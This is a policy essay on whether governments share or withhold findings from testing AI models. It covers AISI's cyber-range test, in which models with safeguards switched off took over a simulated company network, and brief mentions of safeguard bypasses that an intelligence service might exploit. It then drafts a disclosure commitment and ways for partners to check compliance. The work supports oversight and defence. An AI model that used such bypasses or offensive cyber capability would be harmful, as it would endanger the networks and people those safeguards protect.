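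The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards switched off. AISI spent five months building the test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences. AISI had deliberately left a way in to its earlier tests but planted none in this one, so a model had to find its own.

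GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected part of the network in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

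AISI also disclosed weaknesses in its test, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several. No human or AI security team was responding to the attack, one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

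A partner government that read only the headline result could easily overestimate the danger. With the caveats, it could work out which of its own networks resembled the test and which had better defences. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It still advised British organisations to treat cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to take old systems offline if they couldn't patch or monitor them properly, advice that organisations abroad, such as a hospital in Lyon, could also follow.

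AISI also wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". This probably refers to the limits of testing, since any test finds only what a model can do with a particular budget and set of tools. More money, better supporting software or a human guide could all have improved the models' performance. On its own, the phrase could also suggest that AISI was keeping worse results secret, but that reading is less natural.

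The prime minister received the findings before a speech on 30 November about keeping AI under human control, a day before the public did. It isn't known whether AISI also briefed partners in advance. By the time AISI published the findings, customers had been using the model, with safeguards, for about two weeks, so a foreign ministry that relied on AISI's publications would have learned of this result too late to prepare for the launch.

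### Britain also repairs its own systems first

Britain is also using advanced models to find flaws in its own systems. In his October speech, Narayan said two government pilots had identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities and that officials were working to patch such flaws faster. He also announced a task force to protect government from AI attacks. He wanted officials to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers could exploit them, and he wanted Britain to become one of the hardest countries to attack with AI.

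This closely resembles the American reason for testing first, but Narayan didn't ask developers to keep their models from anyone else while Britain made its repairs. That is weak evidence of British restraint, because the models at issue came from American companies and Britain has had less opportunity to make such a request.

Narayan gave only a total for the flaws. Many were probably mistakes in how officials had set up particular government systems, and an ally would have no use for those. Others may have been in commercial software that ministries across Europe also run. Britain could report these flaws to the vendors, or put them through its Equities Process if GCHQ wanted to keep them secret. The public total doesn't show how many flaws were of each kind, or whether Britain told anyone about them.

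In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million and said it would invest in AI tools to find vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. As Britain finds more flaws, it will have to decide more often whether to warn others, and its allies may start asking it the questions it asked Washington in September.

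### Findings that governments did pass on

The best American example of openness is CAISI's prompt report to OpenAI about flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which came from joint research with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The two institutes were also supposed to share access to models, which AISI listed alongside joint tests and research when it announced the 2024 agreement with the United States. Washington's request in September 2026 went against the spirit of that agreement, which Britain could not enforce.

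In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its new Australian counterpart to work on evaluation methods and share research findings. Jade Leung, one of the British institute's leaders, had visited Australia the previous year to meet officials. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Olivia Shen, an Australian researcher who helped to organise the visit, called the British institute a template for others.

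These examples show that governments often share findings when doing so also serves their own interests. AISI's December publication, for instance, warned British businesses, and foreign governments benefited because anybody could read it. None of the examples involved a finding that an intelligence service was known to want for its own operations, so they are weak evidence of how a government would handle such a finding.

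### How the cases became public

Nearly all the documented cases concern access to a model or the timing of that access. The table shows how each one became public.

| Case | What others went without | Who went without it | Reason given | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's red-teaming report, from late 2024 | The findings | The public | Fear of a political clash, according to unnamed sources | Those sources spoke to WIRED |
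| Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Access | European authorities, among others | Risk of misuse | Anthropic announced a limited release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Access, and details of the concern | All foreign nationals; Anthropic also lacked the details | National security | Anthropic published a statement |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Early access | Everyone outside an approved list | Security concerns | An unnamed source spoke to Axios |
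| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Access | Organisations outside the United States | None | Anthropic stated it, and AISI's director confirmed it |
| The White House request, September 2026 | Access before American testing | AISI and other partners | Securing American systems first | Officials spoke to Politico and Bloomberg |

In most of these cases a company knew about the restriction and had a reason to explain it. Anthropic had to tell its customers why Fable 5 had stopped working, and AISI's director had to answer a parliamentary committee. If the NSA found a bypass in a French model and decided to use it, no customer would lose service and no company would need to issue a statement. The few officials who knew would break the law by telling a journalist.

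Ordinary government secrecy makes such a case even harder to spot. In January 2026 a member of the British parliament asked whether AISI had received early access to models from four American companies. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders who can't find out which models AISI tested are unlikely to notice a missing result.

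The lack of known cases is evidence against governments hiding many findings, but it does little to show whether they are hiding a few. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each serious hidden finding had a 5% chance of becoming public in any year. The chance that none had come out after two years would be about 0.6% (0.95^100) if governments were hiding 50 findings, 36% (0.95^20) if they were hiding ten, and 74% if they were hiding three.

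The calculation assumes that each secret leaks independently of the others, which is optimistic. The Shadow Brokers exposed a whole collection of NSA tools at once, after years in which hardly anyone outside the agency had seen them. If AI findings also tend to leak in batches, a government could be hiding many of them without any appearing in the public record.

AISI was only three years old in November 2026, while the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before the public heard of it, and the secret of Crypto AG lasted for decades. An AI finding may never stay usable that long. An intelligence service could exploit a bypass for six months and lose it when the developer released a new version, without anyone outside ever learning of it.

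Companies can hold important findings too. The security firm Calif discovered the PHP flaws during an audit OpenAI paid for, and told PHP's developers privately. Details leaked on 20 October, a day before the planned fix, and France's cybersecurity agency asked local authorities to take websites offline, including the Paris police site, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The rush in France and other countries suggests that governments had little or no private warning. That would be normal for coordinated disclosure and isn't evidence that another government knew and kept quiet.

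Restricting access to a model can also hide a withheld finding, which makes Mythos 5.1 the most worrying case. In September 2026, American organisations could examine it but AISI could not. If an American agency found something dangerous in those weeks and told nobody abroad, Britain could not have found it independently, and AISI's director could report only that his testers didn't have the model.

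## What disclosure commitments could prevent withholding, and could partners check them?

When American organisations had Mythos 5.1 and AISI did not, no agreement obliged the US government to tell the UK government what its testers had found. Governments have accepted duties to disclose other dangers, including murder plots, epidemics, nuclear accidents and software flaws that attackers are already using. A commitment on AI findings could borrow much of the wording of these duties. Their main weakness is that the holder of the secret usually decides whether the duty applies, and a commitment on AI findings would probably share it.

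### The American duty to warn

Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*, sometimes requires American intelligence agencies to warn people whom someone plans to kill. The Director of National Intelligence signed it in July 2015, but the obligation goes back at least several decades in principle, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015).

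The duty begins when an agency has "credible and specific information" about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping. It covers foreigners as well as Americans. One senior officer confirms that the information is good enough for a useful warning, and a different one decides whether to waive the duty. If officials aren't sure a threat meets the threshold, they should warn the intended victim unless a ground for waiver applies. Where possible the agency writes an unclassified tearline, and it can deliver the warning anonymously. In an emergency an agency can warn the intended victim first and inform the agency that supplied the information up to five days later.

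The grounds for waiver are broad. An agency need not warn a suspected terrorist or drug trafficker. It can also stay silent if a warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign service that supplied the information. The agency must record its reasons, but the directive gives the victim no right to sue. For threats to US persons inside the country, Congress has since built on the directive in Title 50 of the *United States Code*.

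Agencies have applied the duty to warn even to a hostile government. In March 2024, American officials warned Russia about a possible attack on large gatherings in Moscow, and later cited that duty as their reason. President Putin publicly compared Western warnings to blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall, even though the Americans had met their obligation to warn.

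Failures to warn are harder to establish. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, sued for records that might show whether American agencies had known of the threat and warned him. The agencies refused to confirm or deny having such records, and the courts let them. Public documents on the duty to warn, such as an internal State Department entry in the Knight Institute's *DOS Wiki*, explain the policy but not what happened in that case.

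The directive would seldom apply to an AI finding, because discovering that a model can break into hospital software doesn't reveal a threat to kill a specific person. But it shows that American agencies can accept a default of telling outsiders what they learned by spying, and have a routine for doing it safely.

### Twenty-four hours under the health rules

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amendments that states adopted in 2024, which have been in force since September 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). A government that detects an unusual outbreak assesses it with a standard decision chart. If the outbreak may be an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, so delaying the assessment also delays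 the deadline.

WHO generally keeps the report from other states until it declares an emergency or another listed condition applies. But if the state where the outbreak began refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" tell other states what it knows. Before 2024, the text used "may" instead. The international network of AI institutes has no central body with a similar power to inform other members when one withholds information.

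The best-known success also shows why states may hesitate to disclose. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to WHO on 24 November 2021. Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules* reported that WHO praised South Africa and Botswana for their speed and openness. Other governments responded by banning travellers from the region. South Africa's foreign ministry called this "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing", according to Quartz's *Omicron travel bans penalize South Africa for being transparent*.

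China's handling of the original outbreak is the usual example of failure. The Hindu's editorial *Limited gains* recalls the criticism that China kept an outbreak that began in November 2019 secret and shared the virus's genetic sequence only on 12 January 2020. This doesn't prove that China missed the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO of an event. That deadline doesn't cover publishing a sequence, and it starts only after officials have made their assessment. The 2005 regulations had no mechanism for settling whether a state had complied.

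### Nuclear accidents

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing until Swedish monitors detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The convention requires the state responsible for an accident to notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency "forthwith" if radioactive material may cross a border in quantities that matter for another country's safety. The state must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the likely spread and the protective measures it is taking. Each state keeps a contact point available at all times.

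The convention lists the facilities and activities it covers, such as reactors, nuclear fuel and waste. States "may" report other accidents, including those involving nuclear weapons, but don't have to. When it joins, a state can also opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice, which leaves an injured neighbour with little more than negotiation.

Japan informed the agency about the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the earthquake in March 2011, but it could hardly have hidden the emergency. A harder case came in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium and no state reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied responsibility. Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify, because the amounts that reached other countries were harmless.

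Other countries learned of the Chernobyl release, and of another radioactive release in 2017, because instruments on their own soil detected them. They have no comparable way to detect a dangerous AI evaluation result kept in a classified building.

### The EU's rules on exploited flaws

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has the most detailed timetable. When a manufacturer learns that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix.

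The company sends all three to Finland's computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The Finnish team passes the notification without delay to its counterparts in every member state where the locks are on sale.

The duty to report falls on manufacturers. A government that discovers a flaw itself may report it but doesn't have to, and the reporting platform doesn't yet handle voluntary reports, according to Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The platform opened on 11 September 2026, too recently to judge how well the rules work. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until 2028.

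The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lists the only grounds on which the Finnish team can delay passing on a notification. If the manufacturer promises a fix within 72 hours, the team can wait, but it must share the notification if the fix doesn't arrive. If the notification alone would let an unskilled attacker exploit the flaw, the team can wait until a fix or other protection exists. It can send a partial warning first, if that is enough for the others to protect themselves. It can also exclude a foreign team whose own systems are insecure until that team has corrected the problem. In every case, it must tell ENISA at once that it is withholding the notification, why, and when it expects to share it.

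The people who run these teams had argued for a short list. Otmar Lendl of the Austrian response team CERT.at wrote in *CRA Vulnerability Reports* (2025) that "too sensitive" shouldn't be an excuse, because teams can mark information to restrict how recipients use it. He also distrusted promises of an imminent fix because he had seen vendors break too many. The Commission allowed a delay for a promised fix anyway, but under the 72-hour limit a broken promise can extend the delay by three days at most.

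The Act itself contains a wider exception. In "particularly exceptional circumstances", such as when sharing would harm the "essential interests" of the member state that received the notification, even ENISA receives only a summary. ENISA can recommend full sharing if it sees a risk to the whole market, but it can't order it. The manufacturer has to raise the exception in its notification, so a government that wanted to use it to hide a flaw would need the company's help, which governments do sometimes get.

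In October 2023, when the law was still a draft, 56 security experts warned of a problem like this in an open letter (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements*, 2023). They wrote that dozens of government agencies would receive a constantly updated list of unpatched flaws and could use it for spying. EFF, which signed the letter, feared that governments would add the flaws to "their offensive arsenals". The experts asked for an explicit ban on using the notifications for intelligence, surveillance or attack. The Act's articles on reporting contain no such ban.

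The experts were right that the Act leaves this open. But a spy agency would gain less from these notifications than from a flaw it had found itself, because the manufacturer already knows about a reported flaw, attackers are already using it, and the Act separately requires a prompt fix.

### What a commitment on AI findings would contain

The most developed proposal for reporting dangerous AI capabilities is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in 2024. Anyone who discovers such a capability would report it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, before the public learns of them. In one example, an unreleased model turns out to be good at cyberattacks, and the government and developers use it to find and fix weaknesses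 in critical infrastructure.

The proposal covers only American companies, law and government, and leaves an international version to further work. The simplest extension would be for each country's coordinator to treat its foreign counterparts as defenders. Thurnherr sorts institutes' information by sensitivity, which could help decide what those counterparts receive. Coordinators could then share it through Barton-Cooper and Gleave's embargoed notice, which goes to all relevant governments at once.

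An agreement between governments that combined these ideas with the existing duties might read as follows.

1. A party must report a finding that a model could cause serious harm in another party's territory. If in doubt, it reports.
2. It gives notice within 24 hours of first recording the result, sends a usable warning within 72 hours, and sends a full report within 14 days of a fix.
3. It may hold back details only because a fix is due within 72 hours, the recipient's systems are insecure, the details are a developer's trade secret, or disclosure would end a specific intelligence operation.
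4. Before using an exception, officials estimate the harm that silence could do in the other parties' countries, and record the estimate.
5. The warning states which model the testers examined, what it did, how sure they are and what the recipient should do. It leaves out the method.
6. Every exception ends after 30 days unless more senior officials renew it.

The trigger for disclosure would be the hardest part of a commitment to write. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* complained that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. The paper warns that companies might report too much because they fear liability, or too little because they fear that legal protections wouldn't cover a report. A numerical threshold, such as success in half of all attempts at a standard network attack, would be clearer. But a government that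 wanted to avoid reporting could stop testing at a 49% success rate, so under the draft, officials are to report in doubtful cases.

AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested, so if the threshold were low, partners would receive so many notices that they would soon stop reading them. A bypass should probably trigger the duty only if it gives users a capability that would itself qualify.

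Under the draft, the clock starts when a tester first records the result, so a government can't extend the deadline by postponing its assessment, as it can under the health rules. This also means more false alarms and corrections. CAISI at first misjudged the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and a one-day notice would often contain similar mistakes. The nuclear convention handles this sensibly by requiring a state to send the information "then available" and add to it later.

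The intelligence exception is the most dangerous clause, but neither the United States nor Britain would likely sign without it. The draft limits the damage by letting a government withhold only details, such as those of a particular flaw or bypass, and not the fact that a model has a dangerous capability. An intelligence service loses fairly little under this limit, since it can still use the model.

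Trade secrets need similar treatment, so that a developer can't use them to block a warning. Agreements on access to models could include the developer's advance consent to any warning that leaves out the method.

The fourth clause would require agencies to count damage to allies, which the VEP's criteria don't. Partners could help estimate this damage by listing their most important software in advance, so agencies wouldn't have to reveal a particular flaw by asking about it. Because such a list would also be very useful to a spy, a partner might reasonably give it only to a defensive agency such as CISA, or give only rough numbers for each product.

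### One finding, day by day

Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan have signed this text. CAISI is testing an American model that its developer plans to launch in six weeks. The testers ask the model to attack a German company's program for controlling pumps at water plants. The numbers in this example are invented.

On day 0, the model takes control of the pumps in 11 of 20 attempts, using three flaws that nobody had reported. The disclosure period starts at noon, when a tester records the first success.

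By noon on day 1, CAISI has told the duty officers in London and Tokyo that an unreleased model has crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. It also informs the developer. The NSA asks to keep one of the three flaws secret because a hostile navy uses the same program at its bases. CAISI reports the other two to the German company.

On day 3, the warning goes out. It gives the model's name, the success rate, the planned launch date and the type of product at risk, and advises water companies to disconnect their pump controllers from the internet. It contains no prompts or description of the flaws.

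On the same day, a panel of officials who have no part in the NSA's operation considers the third flaw. Their records show that 300 British and Japanese plants use the program. They let the NSA withhold the details for 30 days, partly because disconnecting the controllers also protects the plants from most attacks that use the flaw. The VEP still determines whether the German company is told about the flaw.

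On day 10, AISI repeats the test through the developer's servers and finds all three flaws. Because it found the third one itself, originator control doesn't apply, and Britain can decide on its own whether to tell the company. The NSA's case for secrecy is now much weaker, since anyone with a similar model might find the flaw too.

**Day 20.** The German company publishes a patch for the flaws it knows about. The full report on those is due by day 34.

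**Day 33.** The exception expires unless more senior officials have renewed it.

Britain and Japan have 39 days between the warning and the launch on day 42. Without a commitment, they might have learned of the danger only when the developer released the model. The German government hasn't signed, so it depends on the German company or a public advisory for a warning.

The outcome is worse if AISI misses the third flaw and Britain never learns of it. British plants install the patch on day 20, assume they are safe and reconnect their controllers, which exposes them to the flaw that the NSA kept. The Americans could prevent this by advising the plants to stay offline, but British officials would probably guess that something remained unpatched. So a warning that leaves out a flaw can protect a partner only while its advice still covers that flaw.

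### How partners could check

The most direct check is for a partner to test the same model. If CAISI in the US reports nothing unusual and Britain's AISI then finds that the model can attack water plants, British officials can ask whether CAISI knew. But the result wouldn't prove that it did, since testers with different tools and budgets get different results. AISI might also miss a capability that CAISI had found, especially if only CAISI had a version without safeguards.

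Retesting is more likely to expose repeated withholding than a single case. Suppose a partner can retest one model in five, and a retest reproduces a hidden finding 60% of the time. The partner then has a 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, chance of discovering any one hidden finding. If the holder hides ten findings in different models, the partner's chance of discovering at least one is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%.

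Joint tests leave less room for doubt because both sides see the results together, but they can't reveal what either side did alone beforehand. An agency that already knew a model was good at attacking water plants could suggest that the joint test focus on banks. To guard against this, the partner should choose some of the tasks itself and announce them only when the test starts.

Each government would publish yearly counts of how many findings met the trigger, how many it shared on time, how often it used each exception and how many exceptions it renewed. This would take little effort and wouldn't identify any particular finding. The counts would cover every use of an exception, whereas the VEP's public figures omit retained flaws. A partner could compare the counts with its own records. If Washington reported 40 warnings to London and London had logged 31, one of them would have made a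 mistake or a false claim. But the counts wouldn't reveal a finding that an agency never entered in the system.

An outside inspector can read the files behind the numbers. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner already reviews the Equities Process, and the record-keeping rules in ICD 191 would give an American inspector records to review too. An inspector could discover that officials had called an ordinary embarrassment an intelligence operation, or had skipped the required estimate of harm abroad.

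The partner, however, has to trust an inspector who works for the other government and can't show the partner the evidence. The inspector also can't review findings that the agency never recorded, so it would help to give testers a lawful way to tell the inspector about them.

### Proving what a government knew, and when

A cryptographic hash can record a finding without revealing it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. Anthropic has described publishing such hashes for software flaws it had found but couldn't yet disclose.

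A testing institute could do the same. On day 0 it writes up the finding, *m*, and adds a long random number, *r*. It then calculates

c = H(m, r)

where H is the hash function, and sends the string *c* to its partners. The random number stops them from guessing the contents by hashing "flaw in product A", "flaw in product B" and so on until one matches. When the exception ends, the institute hands over *m* and *r*. The partners repeat the calculation, and if they get *c*, they know that the institute had written exactly that report by day 0.

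Giving partners a hash of each file when it is created prevents a government from claiming that it learned of a danger in June when it had known since March. If the agreement also requires the institute to reveal the file behind every hash by a fixed date, partners can see when a file is still being withheld after its exception has expired. A partner that holds 30 hashes and has received 26 files knows that four are outstanding.

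Hashes can't show that a report is true or complete. A dishonest institute could hash one report that calls the model dangerous and another that calls it safe, and later reveal whichever was convenient. Numbering the hashes and requiring the institute to reveal every hashed report would mostly prevent this. But if the institute never hashes a finding, the partner receives no hash and has no reason to suspect anything.

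Developers could fill part of this gap. When an agency tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer has a record of how much testing took place. A developer that saw thousands of simulated attacks in March could tell an inspector, who could then ask where the results were. That would not work if an intelligence service ran its own copy of the model on classified computers. Then none of these checks would reveal an unrecorded finding, and partners would have to rely on a leak or on finding the same thing themselves.

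### Why would the United States sign?

The United States has the leading developers, so it has the most findings to disclose. The White House's request in September 2026 suggests that it would rather decide case by case when allies can see a model. A disclosure commitment would limit that freedom, so the United States would want something in return.

Britain can offer skilled testing, and AISI's tests can reveal mistakes in American results. Partners can also report attacks on their own networks and flaws in software that American agencies use. They may be the first to test models from other countries, some of which are only a few months behind American models. The European Union can now demand access to models under the AI Act, so it may discover things about American models that the US government would want to know before the public does.

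Checking matters here because a promise to exchange findings is worth breaking if nobody will notice. Suppose that hiding one finding is worth 10 to the holder and that being caught would end an exchange worth *V*. If the chance of being caught is *q*, honesty pays when

q × V > 10

If partners have a 12% chance of detecting withholding, the exchange has to be worth more than 83 to deter it. If joint tests and an inspector raise the chance to 50%, the exchange needs to be worth only a little over 20. Better checks can therefore make up for partners having less to offer. The formula assumes the partners would end the exchange if they detected withholding, but Britain might not dare to, since it needs American findings more than the United States needs British ones.

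Partners would also have to avoid repeating the response to Omicron. If the United States warned Brussels about a dangerous model and the Commission used the warning to fine the developer, the next warning would probably be slower. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the mere act of notifying doesn't increase the notifier's liability, and governments could similarly promise not to use a warning by itself as grounds for a fine or a trade restriction. They would have to stay free to act on the danger, though, and developers might see little difference between a penalty for the warning and a ban based on what it revealed.

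Britain persuaded Washington within weeks to drop its September request, so a partner can have some influence even over a reluctant administration. But Britain secured access without any published terms, which is much weaker than a duty to share findings.

### Does a promise with a security exception change anything?

Governments might put every finding that matters under the intelligence exception. Existing duties support this concern. American agencies can waive the duty to warn in order to protect an operation, and the nuclear convention doesn't require states to report accidents with weapons. A commitment on AI might then ensure prompt sharing only of findings that governments would have shared anyway.

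The best reply is that governments often withhold findings for reasons other than espionage, such as trade secrets, politics or a lack of time. Under the draft, saying nothing would break a rule for the first time, and a tester could cite the text when a superior hesitated to disclose.

Using the exception would also be harder than staying silent is now. An official who isn't running the operation would have to approve its use, record the likely harm to allies, and justify the decision again to someone more senior after 30 days. Agencies sometimes change their minds when they review a decision, as the ten reconsidered flaws in the VEP's 2023 figures show. Because the exception covers only details, the ally would still learn that the model is dangerous.

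This reply is convincing for most delays and for ordinary caution, but much less so when the partner itself is the target of the operation. An American service using a bypass in a French model against French ministries wouldn't warn France, and it would have strong reason to keep the finding out of any file that would be counted or inspected. France's own testers would protect it better, because they could find the bypass first.
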